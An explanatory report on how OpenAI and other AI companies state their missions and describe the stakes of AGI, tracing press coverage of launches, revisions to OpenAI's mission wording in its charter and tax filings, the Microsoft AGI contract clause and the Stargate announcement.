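# How AI companies announce their missions and describe the stakes of artificial general intelligence to the press

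## What a mission announcement is and how it reaches the news

A mission announcement is a public text in which a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) says what it is ultimately trying to build and what that could do to the world. OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has regularly made such announcements since its founding in 2015, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have published similar statements. Most firms describe their purpose by naming a product or a market, but several AI companies describe a technology that could bring general prosperity or, if it goes badly wrong, end human civilisation.

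The central term in these texts is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. George Musser's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes how a phrase from technical papers came to influence trillions of dollars in investment and add to fears of human displacement, even as its meaning shifted.

### AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

AGI, as a working definition, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. The people who use the term most do not agree on a better definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By 2024 the company's About page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, used the wording "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". These tests differ because much paid work is physical. On a plain reading,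 the charter's test includes nursing and plumbing, and a program could be smarter than everyone alive without being able to do either.

Definitions of AGI vary more widely outside OpenAI. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) sorts them by the choices behind them. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and his co-author Michael Bhaskar proposed giving a system $100,000 and seeing whether it can turn that into $1 million over several months. They call a system that passes "artificial capable intelligence". Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, proposed testing whether a machine can go into an average American home and make coffee. DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* leaves out physical tasks and does not measure by economic value alone. A trading program on a server might pass Suleyman's test but would fail Wozniak's. *Unsocial Intelligence* argues that nobody can choose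 among such tests neutrally, because each one contains a judgement about which abilities are worth having. A test of economically valuable work, for instance, assumes that other work is worth less.

Experts can look at the same models and disagree about whether AGI exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because people could give them an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who made AGI a field of study, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first. So readers cannot check a company's claim that AGI is near, or here, until they know which test the company has in mind.

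Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The early AGI researchers expected it to follow AGI because they saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level. One of them, Ben Goertzel, called that level "an arbitrary point" in conversation with Musser. Superintelligence requires a high level of ability as well as breadth, while generality requires only breadth. A pocket calculator is superhuman at one narrow job, while the first large language models had breadth but could barely construct an argument. Company texts tend not to distinguish the two concepts. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), used "superintelligence", "truly general AI" and "AGI" within a few lines of one another without defining any of them.

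An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent collapse of civilisation. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered. Altman's statement uses the broader term "catastrophic harm", and his example of a new risk is a model that makes it easier to create a pathogen. He does not specify how many deaths he has in mind.

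### The documents and their readers

Companies state their purpose in many kinds of document, and much of the wording depends on the intended reader. A launch post, which introduces a new product on the company's website, is mainly for customers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, about a model released in September 2026, opens with "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you" and then gives test results. A charter or mission page is more for staff and recruits. OpenAI's About page put the mission just above links to its offices and job openings, followed by a line about the range of disciplines the company needs. The company's charter also promises to limit conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders, which matters most to people considering either role.

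Companies write press releases for reporters to copy from, with a headline, the facts in order of importance, and a few quotable sentences from an executive. An executive's essay is longer and looser, and may address several groups. In *Our principles*, for example, Altman answers people who have looked at OpenAI's accounts. He grants that "buying huge amounts of compute [computing power] while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird, and attributes this to the company's belief in universal prosperity. In the same passage, he suggests to governments that they may need new economic models.

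Companies also prepare versions of their mission announcements for lawmakers and regulators. In April 2018, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, Jack Clark, opened his written testimony to the US House of Representatives with the company's goal of ensuring that powerful AI "benefits all of humanity" (Clark, 2018). Congress was therefore hearing about the technology from someone whose job included presenting the company. Officials, outside researchers and specialist reporters also read system cards, the technical reports that companies issue with new models to record the models' abilities and safety test results.

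A prospectus is a document for investors that a company files with the securities regulator (in the United States, usually on Form S-1) before it first sells shares to the public. It must include a section on risks that could harm the company, and investors can sue over false or misleading statements. An executive who exaggerates in an essay runs no comparable risk, at least while the company is private.

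### From briefing to headline

Few people read any of these documents. Most learn about them from the news, and the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a well-documented example.

Carl Franzen (2026) told readers in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI had sent its launch materials to the technology site VentureBeat in advance. On launch day, the company held a closed briefing for reporters. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, spoke along with several of its researchers and ended the session with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Franzen's story went online at 18:00:12 UTC. Ina Fried's (2026) Axios story, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, followed seven seconds later. Both headlines included Brockman's closing line.

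Timing that close usually means an embargo, an agreement under which reporters receive material early and hold their stories until a set hour, although neither Franzen nor Fried mentions one. An embargo gives reporters time to read and ask questions, and it gets the company many stories at an hour it chooses. But reporters have little chance to consult anyone else. Everyone Fried quoted in the first version of her story worked for OpenAI.

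Other outlets then copy the story. News agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press sell their reports, known as wire copy, to other outlets, which often print them with few changes. Websites that collect news also reuse reports. Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026) repeated Fried's headline and quotations the same day. Two days later, the Chinese portal Sina ran the line in the headline *GPT-6发布，OpenAI总裁布罗克曼自信放话“欢迎来到AGI时代”* (2026). Sina got the story from a site called IT Home, which got it from Business Insider.

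Brockman's slogan was repeated more widely than his qualifications. At the briefing he presented the arrival of AGI as his personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra qualified, saying, "I think it might be about this model." He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to an account in The New Stack quoted in M.G. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect (OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft had given it legal weight) and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stated that the company was not officially calling the model AGI. Fried included the qualifications in her article, but her headline attributed his words to OpenAI. Sina's story opened by saying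 OpenAI had announced that Astra had already reached the industry's most sought-after milestone. The change from a guarded personal opinion to a company declaration took two days and could have happened without anyone making anything up.

Reporters also chose their own emphasis and questioned some of OpenAI's claims. Emily Forlini, who attended the same briefing for Fortune, focused her headline on the model's ability to operate a computer. Her article, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026), notes that researchers dispute the definition of AGI. It gives OpenAI's definition as a system that does "all" economically valuable work as well as humans or better, whereas the charter's wording is "most" and "outperform". Franzen questioned the most striking number in the launch materials, a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, because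 OpenAI had run Astra inside its own supporting software, while rival models' scores could come from other set-ups. Nvidia had shown in August how much such software can raise a score.

Siegler concluded more bluntly that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI lost nothing by using it as one. Altman's own remarks give this some support, since Fortune (2025) reported that only a year earlier he had called AGI "not a super-useful term". But a marketing term can still refer to something real, and Siegler's point is about the term. How capable Astra is remains a separate question, and the test results, unlike the slogan, provide evidence about it.

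### Frames

The headlines in Fortune and Axios differed because their writers picked out different parts of the same event. Communication scholars call this framing. *Sociotechnical imaginaries and public communication* (Brause, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard account by the American scholar Robert Entman, in which framing something means selecting some aspects of it and making them more salient in a text. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. A text need not do all four, and what it omits can be as informative as what it includes.

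Brockman's case for computer use is a simple example. He told Franzen and the other reporters that the problem is a bottleneck in getting AI to work with ordinary software. The cause is that programmers have to build a separate connection to every tool. His practical judgement is that an agent that uses a screen and keyboard as people do is "extremely useful", and the remedy is Astra.

Altman's *Our principles* applies the same structure to a much larger problem, that a handful of companies might end up controlling superintelligence. He says little about the cause beyond the technology's own potential to concentrate power. He judges a decentralised future to be "much better". As a remedy, he proposes putting general AI into as many hands as possible, building a great deal of infrastructure, and having democratic processes settle the key decisions. Much of this remedy would be carried out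 through OpenAI's own business. A competition lawyer could accept Altman's statement of the problem word for word, but diagnose a different cause and recommend breaking up the companies.

### Expectations and imaginaries

Framing explains how a text steers its readers' attention. The sociology of expectations, associated with the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente among others, studies what happens when people act on what they have read. Its starting point is that promises about a technology help to bring it about. When a company promises a machine that can do most human work, investors who find this plausible or fear missing out put in money, and engineers join for the money and the interesting problems. The company can then build something better, which makes the original promise more believable and attracts more investment and engineers. Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial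 General Intelligence*, applies this reasoning to AGI and adds van Lente's point that vague promises last longer. A failed insulin project is hard to rescue because insulin has one use, but if a technology that might do anything disappoints in one field, its promoters can try another. Belsunces Gonçalves coins the term "deep hype" for promises of this kind about a future so distant that nobody can test them now.

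His paper is theoretical. It relies on statements by the industry's leaders and does not measure how much money or how many recruits any particular promise brought in. He also seriously doubts that AGI is feasible, a view that quickly became dated. By September 2026, Astra was scoring 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The mechanism he describes does not depend on that doubt, because it works for true promises as well as false ones. If a forecast attracts enough capital and talent, it may come true partly for that reason, and its success would then be poor evidence of the forecaster's foresight.

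Sociotechnical imaginaries are "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" reached through science and technology, according to the definition that Brause and colleagues quote. The term comes from science and technology studies, where Sheila Jasanoff did much to develop it. An imaginary is broader than an expectation about a machine because it includes a picture of how people ought to live and who should bring that about. Scholars first used the idea to study nation-states and later extended it to corporations and other bodies. To be "publicly performed", a vision must be expressed in public and backed with action, which is how it wins supporters and investment. Altman's statement fits this part well because he describes a world of "widespread flourishing" and offers it as the reason for building data centres around the world. The "collectively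 held" part is harder to satisfy. One executive's essay competes with other people's visions, and its vision becomes an imaginary only if enough investors, officials and citizens come to share it. Brause and colleagues do not specify how much support is enough.

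## OpenAI's founding announcement and the changes to its mission statement

OpenAI first presented its vision to the public on 11 December 2015, in a blog post by Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher formerly at Google. The post, *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), is about a page long and is still on the company's website. OpenAI has since revised or given up much of what it promised there. In 2026 critics cited one later revision of the mission as evidence that the company had put profit ahead of safety.

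### The post of 11 December 2015

The founders described OpenAI as a nonprofit research company. Its goal was to "advance digital intelligence" in whatever way would probably do humanity the most good, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Because a nonprofit has no shareholders to make money for, the founders expected to "better focus on a positive human impact".

OpenAI went further in its application to the US Internal Revenue Service for tax-exempt status, writing that it "does not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It also had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit firms. A spokesperson has since said that developing products is the best way for OpenAI to accomplish its mission.

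The founders were more careful about openness. They wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish papers, blog posts or code, and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world. The post did not require researchers to publish or commit OpenAI to releasing every system it built.

The founders wrote that AI systems at the time had "impressive but narrow capabilities", but that researchers would keep removing the limits until, in the extreme case, machines matched people on "virtually every intellectual task". This is close to the usual meaning of AGI, although the post does not contain the term. They found it "hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society", and just as hard to imagine the harm it might do "if built or used incorrectly". They did not mention extinction, describe any particular disaster or give a date.

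Much of the argument rests on the words "if built or used incorrectly." If the danger lies in how people build and use the technology, it matters a great deal who builds it first. The founders concluded that the world would need "a leading research institution" able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest, and they hoped to become that institution. In this framing, the remedy for a dangerous technology was another laboratory working on it. That remedy depends on the laboratory staying unselfish while it competes to lead, so its nonprofit status was central to the argument.

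### The first coverage

Two outlets put Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, in their headlines, although he was one of two co-chairs (with Altman) and one of nine donors. Futurism's *Elon Musk Helps Launch OpenAI, Non-Profit Dedicated to Artificial Intelligence* left out the money. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) led with both Musk and the money, and added a subheading about preventing "an AI superpower takeover", a danger the founders had not mentioned. Fortune (2015) identified the backers by the companies they had founded or run and called the research team "a who's who in artificial intelligence". TNW quoted the passage on benefit and damage in full and asked whether OpenAI could get other AI developers to help or to open up their own work.

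The most sceptical story, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, compared OpenAI's premise with the research its reporter had seen that week at the field's largest technical conference, in Montreal. A symposium there had discussed everything from unemployment to the survival of the human race, but most of the conference consisted of new mathematical techniques, which gave little reason to fear for humanity's future. The reporter thought that even toddler-like intelligence would need much more than deep learning had so far provided, but considered it a reasonable time to start the conversation.

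Some press coverage was imprecise about whether OpenAI had received the $1 billion or only been promised it. The founders wrote that the funders "have committed" the sum and that OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. Fortune repeated the qualification about spending but described the money as already "donated", and TNW wrote of "nearly $1 billion in funding". The contributions listed on ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page, which collects the nonprofit's tax data, total about $133 million for 2016 to 2021, roughly 13% of the pledge. They peaked at $49.9 million in 2018 and fell to $3,066 by 2021.

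This does not show that the donors broke their word. OpenAI had said it would spend slowly, and its expenses for 2016 to 2018 came to about $91 million. From 2019, backers could also invest in its for-profit arm instead of donating. But the $1 billion was a promise with no published timetable, and the headlines made it sound like money OpenAI already had.

### A word missing from the launch post

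The launch post on OpenAI's website today differs slightly from the one reporters read in 2015. In the current version, the founders say that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted on launch day by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, reproduces the full text, and its version of the sentence ends "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review quoted the same ending from OpenAI's website. Two separate copies make a transcription error very unlikely, so OpenAI must have changed the sentence after publishing it. The page still has its 2015 date and no note of a revision.

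It is unclear when or why "safely" was removed. Futurism's launch story paraphrased the sentence without the word, so the edit could have come within days, or Futurism may have shortened the sentence itself. Somebody also updated the Twitter handle and removed an email address, which suggests routine maintenance at some point, and "as is possible safely" is clumsy enough that an editor might have wanted to smooth it.

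The meaning did change, though. In the original, safety limits how widely OpenAI should share AI, so the company could keep a dangerous system to itself without contradicting the sentence. The current version has no such limit. A company planning to hold back its models would have had good reason to keep the old wording, so it is hard to see the edit as an attempt to rewrite history.

### The Charter of 2018

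The founders' broad goal soon became a mission to build AGI. An early About page, from when OpenAI had 60 full-time staff, gave the mission as "to build safe AGI" and to spread its benefits as widely and evenly as possible. OpenAI called AGI "the most significant technology ever created by humans" and warned that, in the long term, it expected to keep some technologies private "when there are safety concerns".

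The Charter replaced the 2015 goal of acting in the way most likely to benefit humanity with the mission OpenAI still uses, to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The word "ensure" implies a guarantee, where the earlier goal was to improve the odds. OpenAI would try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" directly, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so.

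The OpenAI Charter uses the word "safe" in the sentence after the mission statement and has a separate section on long-term safety. In that section, OpenAI promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to get other developers to adopt that research. It worried that the last stage of development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical condition for this would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

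Few companies promise to stop competing when they are losing, and the promise would be expensive to keep. It also lets OpenAI judge whether a rival is value-aligned and how likely it is to succeed, with the details left to "case-by-case agreements". If OpenAI did not want to stop, it could dispute the rival's values or chances of success.

The Charter also answers an obvious objection to the 2015 post, that people worried about a dangerous technology should not be building it. It says OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". That may be true, but every serious competitor could make the same argument, and if they all acted on it, they would produce the race that OpenAI feared.

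Packt, a publisher for software developers, reported at the time that OpenAI's mission was to make sure "artificial intelligence", rather than AGI, benefits everyone. That is a much wider task, since it would include AI already in use in 2018, such as spam filters and photo apps.

### Nine tax returns

Tax-exempt organisations of OpenAI's size in the United States file a public annual return, Form 990, that includes a brief description of their mission. An officer signs the return under penalty of perjury. The programmer Simon Willison copied the mission text from OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024 into version-control software, which shows the edits between versions. Willison (2026) argues in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* that the description has legal weight because the IRS can use it to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption.

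| Tax year | What OpenAI changed in the mission field | "safe AI technology" | "safely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | First wording, including a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities" | Yes | No |
| 2018–2019 | Removed the sentence on open sharing | Yes | No |
| 2020 | Removed "as a whole" after "benefit humanity" | Yes | No |
| 2021 | Replaced "advance digital intelligence" with "build general-purpose artificial intelligence" | Yes | No |
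| 2022–2023 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 | Replaced the whole text with the Charter's short sentence | No | No |

The first version of the mission statement combined the goal in the launch post with a wish to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to work as part of a larger community. Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofits' filings, has this text for 2016. The 2018 return, on Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* page for that year, omits the sentence about community and open sharing. The deletion could reflect a commercial motive, since OpenAI had taken Microsoft's first investment by the time an officer signed the return in November 2019. It could also reflect the safety reason OpenAI gave in its 2018 Charter, where it wrote that safety and security concerns would reduce its "traditional publishing".

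The loss of "as a whole" in 2020 looks less important. The same edit left part of the next sentence without a subject ("and want to help the world build safe AI technology"), so whoever made it was probably not weighing every word. The changes for 2021, which Intellispect reproduces, were larger. OpenAI's "goal" became a "mission", and AI that was "most likely to benefit" humanity became AI that "benefits" it. OpenAI had wanted to help the world build safe AI, but now it aimed to "develop and responsibly deploy" safe AI itself, which describes a company with products.

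The word "safely" first appears in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022, which describes the mission as building AI "that safely benefits humanity" and lists ChatGPT among the year's accomplishments. The return for 2023, which Altman signed on 13 November 2024, has the same mission statement. The return for 2024, which he signed on 17 November 2025, omits "safely" and has one sentence in the mission field: "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity."

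OpenAI made this deletion official in November 2025, though people usually date it to 2024, the tax year the form covers. OpenAI had completed its restructuring in October 2025, and the form already uses the nonprofit's new name, the OpenAI Foundation.

The change became news in February 2026. OpenAI's IRS returns have "safely" in the mission field for only two of nine tax years, but Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, told Fortune's readers that OpenAI had removed a word "found in every IRS filing previously". Gioino's list of the wordings first has "safely" in 2022, and the 2020 return has "safe AI technology" instead. The wording changed five times, not six as the headline says, because the six wordings include the original.

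Gioino was right on a more important point, that the 2024 mission text was the first not to mention safety. Every mission text from 2016 to 2023 had the phrase "safe AI technology". The 2024 return does mention safety outside the mission field. When OpenAI described setting up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, it wrote of the importance of AI that "safely benefits humanity".

### The charge that OpenAI abandoned safety

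Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, was the first to notice the new wording. In remarks that Gioino quotes, Ebrahim argued that the changes "explicitly signal" that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safe products. He added that if neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it".

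In the restructuring announcement cited by Gioino, OpenAI said it had "rephrased" its mission while keeping the same goal, and that it planned to achieve the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI".

The dates support OpenAI on one point, because the short sentence is older than the restructuring. It had been in the Charter since 2018, and it was also in the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, which set its legal purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which urged the authorities to stop the restructuring and protect the nonprofit's charitable purpose, quoted the sentence from the articles as that purpose. Leaving "safely" out of the sentence does not prove indifference to safety, since OpenAI used the same wording in 2018, when it also promised to stop competing with a safer rival.

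But the tax form only partly matches the Charter. Its statement ends before the Charter's next sentence, which makes a commitment to "safe and beneficial AGI." OpenAI could easily have copied that sentence too, since it had written several sentences in the same field in each of the previous eight returns.

The same edit that removed "safely" also removed "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which is better evidence for Ebrahim's claim about profits. That phrase had been in the launch post and all eight earlier tax returns, though the Charter's mission sentence has no equivalent. Willison joked that OpenAI could "finally start focusing on that need". But investors had been putting money into the for-profit arm since 2019, so the phrase had been hard to defend for years, and removing it made the form more accurate. If OpenAI's priorities changed, they probably changed when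 it took on investors who expected a return, well before the edit.

The argument about accountability is stronger, although the tax form may be the wrong document to rely on. A regulator who wanted to enforce the nonprofit's purpose would start with the articles of incorporation and could use the description on a tax return only to help interpret them. A regulator could also argue that the short sentence implies safety, because AGI that caused a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity. Ebrahim could fairly reply that a duty is easier to enforce when it is written down.

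An earlier deletion, which neither Willison nor Gioino mentions, matters more for this argument. In the return for 2022, OpenAI wrote that its related companies were legally bound to pursue the mission, "such as following uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit", and that they would do so "unencumbered by profit incentives". The return for 2023 keeps the legal duty but omits this explanation of it. Altman signed that version a year before OpenAI dropped "safely" from its mission statement.

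### After the restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business into a more conventional for-profit company, OpenAI Group, in which investors can own shares without a cap on profits. According to Gioino, the Foundation holds 26% of it and Microsoft 27%, while employees and other investors own the rest. The Foundation alone appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, so the "74% control" that Gioino describes the nonprofit as giving up is a share of ownership. The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation and oversees safety practices across the organisation.

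In theory, the Foundation could still enforce a duty of safety that its mission statement omits. But all of its current directors except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sit on the company's board. Directors who approved a risky product for the company would have to overrule themselves at the Foundation to block it.

OpenAI has not put "safely" back into the mission sentence, but it often mentions safety nearby. *Built for broad benefit*, a later statement of OpenAI's plans, gives the short mission sentence immediately after a warning that powerful systems must remain "safe, aligned with human intent, and subject to human control". In *Our principles*, Altman describes releasing models in stages so that society has time to adapt to each, and adds that OpenAI also needs to make the systems themselves safe.

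The commitments around the mission have become less specific, however. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* compares Altman's text with the Charter and finds that suggestions for governments and the industry as a whole have replaced phrases such as "we will" and "we commit". The Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival specified who would act and gave an example of when, so if a rival came close to AGI, outsiders could at least ask whether OpenAI had kept its word. They can check much less when a statement says only that powerful systems "must remain safe".

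## Two funding announcements: Microsoft and OpenAI in 2019, Stargate in 2025

OpenAI has also used its mission to explain why it needs so much money. In July 2019, less than four years after its founders described it as a nonprofit with no need for a financial return, it accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. In January 2025, Altman went to the White House to help announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. Both times the partners said they were working towards AGI, but they gave different reasons for wanting it.

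### The release of 22 July 2019

Microsoft (2019) published the news in a press release that quoted both chief executives. The companies would jointly build supercomputers on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. OpenAI would move its services to Azure, and Microsoft would become its "preferred partner" for selling new AI technologies. Microsoft called the partnership "exclusive" in the headline but did not explain in the list of terms what was exclusive about it. In his post for OpenAI (2019), Brockman named Microsoft as the company's "exclusive cloud provider". Microsoft therefore gained a customer as well as a stake, because OpenAI wanted the money mainly for computing power and could now rent that only from Microsoft.

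Altman made the largest claim in the release, saying that the creation of AGI will be "the most important technological development in human history" and could "shape the trajectory of humanity". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, mentioned AI but not AGI. He made the weaker claim that AI is "one of the most transformative technologies of our time" and said Microsoft wanted to "democratize AI" while keeping safety "front and center".

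The companies' joint passages are closer to Nadella's tone. In them, the partners present themselves as working on "secure, trustworthy and ethical AI" and hope that AGI will help people with climate change, healthcare and education. In Entman's terms, the problem is a set of global troubles that experts have failed to solve. The cause is that existing AI works well only on the task it was trained for, and the remedy is a computing platform "of unprecedented scale", which Microsoft would supply. Danger is only implied. Altman called it crucial to deploy AGI "safely and securely" but did not describe what might happen otherwise, whereas in 2015 OpenAI's founders had at least mentioned damage to society.

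Brockman's post has a more careful version of Altman's sentence, beginning with "We believe". Brockman called the creation of "beneficial AGI" the most important development in history, whereas Altman's wording would also cover a disastrous AGI. Brockman added that society would have to be "well-prepared" for beneficial AGI.

He also defined AGI without the Charter's test of economic value, as a system that masters more fields than any one person could, each to the level of a world expert, "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". As evidence that such a machine was possible, he listed one advance for each year from 2012 to 2019, starting with computer vision and ending with programs that write text. He argued that all of them came from deep neural networks running on ever more computing power. If he was right, OpenAI's main need was money for computers. He wrote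 that the obvious way to earn it was to build a product, but that this "would mean changing our focus"; OpenAI released ChatGPT little more than three years later.

### How reporters handled the sentence

Reporters quoted Altman's version from the press release rather than Brockman's, several of them without comment. *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Next-Level AI Research* (Desmond, 2019) introduces the quotation by explaining that Altman saw the stakes as uniquely high. It then says that Nadella "echoed" this outlook, which hides the difference between the two men.

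Altman's sentence came closest to a headline in ITPro's *Microsoft's $1bn OpenAI partnership underpinned with closer Azure ties*, where the line under the headline applied his superlative to "efforts to create generalised AI". Altman had predicted the importance of a future achievement, but ITPro's wording gave the same importance to work already under way, including OpenAI's.

A Bloomberg report by Dina Bass, which Fortune also ran, used the sentence in an odder way. Bass recalled Musk's fear that computers might teach themselves until they eclipsed people, wrote that the companies had "addressed such concerns", and then quoted Altman. His call for safe deployment briefly addresses them, but his agreement that AGI will change everything is unlikely to reassure people who fear that it will. Bass was more critical of the deal itself, calling it "an about-face of sorts" for a group that some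 had seen as a counterweight to the large technology companies.

The Register, a British technology site, treated the claim with irony. The full headline of its story, *Microsoft bungs a billion bucks at biz developing AI* (2019), adds that this AI "will take our jobs", and the story introduces Altman's sentence with the words "Taking care not to understate his case". More seriously, it contrasts the Charter's promise not to "unduly concentrate power" with OpenAI's decision to work more closely with Microsoft. Kahn (2019) made the same contrast the subject of *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, a headline that ends "Got Into Bed With Microsoft".

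Few writers asked whether anyone could build AGI. MIT Technology Review did, reporting that many AI researchers thought it unachievable and calling Microsoft's bet "definitely a risky one". A Fortune feature on the deal quoted Chris Nicholson, head of the AI company Pathmind, who described AGI as "a kind of religious argument" that divides Silicon Valley into believers and unbelievers. Microsoft's investment paid off, although people still disagreed about whether AGI was possible. By October 2025, after putting in more money, the company had a holding worth about $135 billion.

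### What AGI meant in the contracts

AGI was also the point at which Microsoft would start to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology. Brockman's post implies this, since OpenAI offered to license only "pre-AGI technologies". VentureBeat reported that OpenAI later explained the arrangement publicly. The nonprofit's board, which then had six members, would decide when OpenAI had "attained AGI", and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft from disputing it. The Charter's definition, with its phrase "most economically valuable work", would have left plenty of room for dispute over whether a system qualified.

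In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more precise test for AGI in 2023. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

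The companies' test for AGI seems to have been stricter than the $100 billion in profit to which critics often reduce it. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the profit requirement was added to a test much like the Charter's, so a lucrative program that did only one job would presumably have failed. The test also concerned the ability to earn the money, and it is unclear how anyone would have measured that before OpenAI earned it.

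The $100 billion figure is less well supported than the clause itself. Both companies publicly acknowledged that their contract depended on AGI, but the figure comes from one news organisation's account of documents that OpenAI gave to investors, which other outlets repeated. It is plausible as a payment term, because OpenAI had capped its early investors' returns and the threshold would have stopped it from cutting Microsoft off before its technology could pay those returns in full. OpenAI was making a loss at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so Microsoft was at little risk of being cut off for some years.

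The companies changed the procedure in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Microsoft (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an "independent expert panel" would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive rights. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would have ended at verification or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. It also became free to pursue AGI without OpenAI, and soon started a superintelligence programme. The announcement does not name the panel's members or give the definition of AGI they would apply.

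The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft's announcement does not contain the term AGI. Willison and the technology site The Verge concluded that the clause no longer applied, and Brockman's remark in September that the term no longer had any contractual effect confirms their reading. He welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" four months after the term had stopped affecting the payments. A year earlier, the same welcome would have raised the question of whether OpenAI was about to cut off its largest partner.

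### Stargate at the White House

Stargate was announced on 21 January 2025, Donald Trump's first full day back as president. Altman stood beside Larry Ellison, chairman of the software and cloud company Oracle, and Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2025) described Stargate as a new American company that would invest "$500 billion at least" and create over 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately".

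The companies were a little more careful. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) says the new company "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years and will start deploying $100 billion immediately. OpenAI also promises "hundreds of thousands" of jobs but gives no date for them. Son called the full sum a goal and explained how he had arrived at it. He had promised Trump $100 billion in December, Trump had told him to "go for $200", and now he had come back with $500 billion. He was partly joking, but none of the speakers gave any other explanation of the figure in their opening remarks.

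Stargate was to be privately funded. Its first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, with SoftBank responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Trump was to speed up the work through emergency declarations and make it easy for the builders to generate their own electricity. On the same day, Microsoft gave up the exclusivity it had obtained in 2019 (Microsoft, 2025). It would still get the first chance to supply new computing capacity, but OpenAI could go to a rival if Microsoft could not meet its needs (Fortune, 2025).

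Son made the boldest prediction. "I think AGI is coming very, very soon," he said, adding that artificial superintelligence would follow and solve problems that people had never expected to solve. Altman, who spoke more briefly, called Stargate "the most important project of this era" and was pleased "for AGI to get built here". He had used a similar superlative in 2019, but for the technology itself rather than a construction programme in one country.

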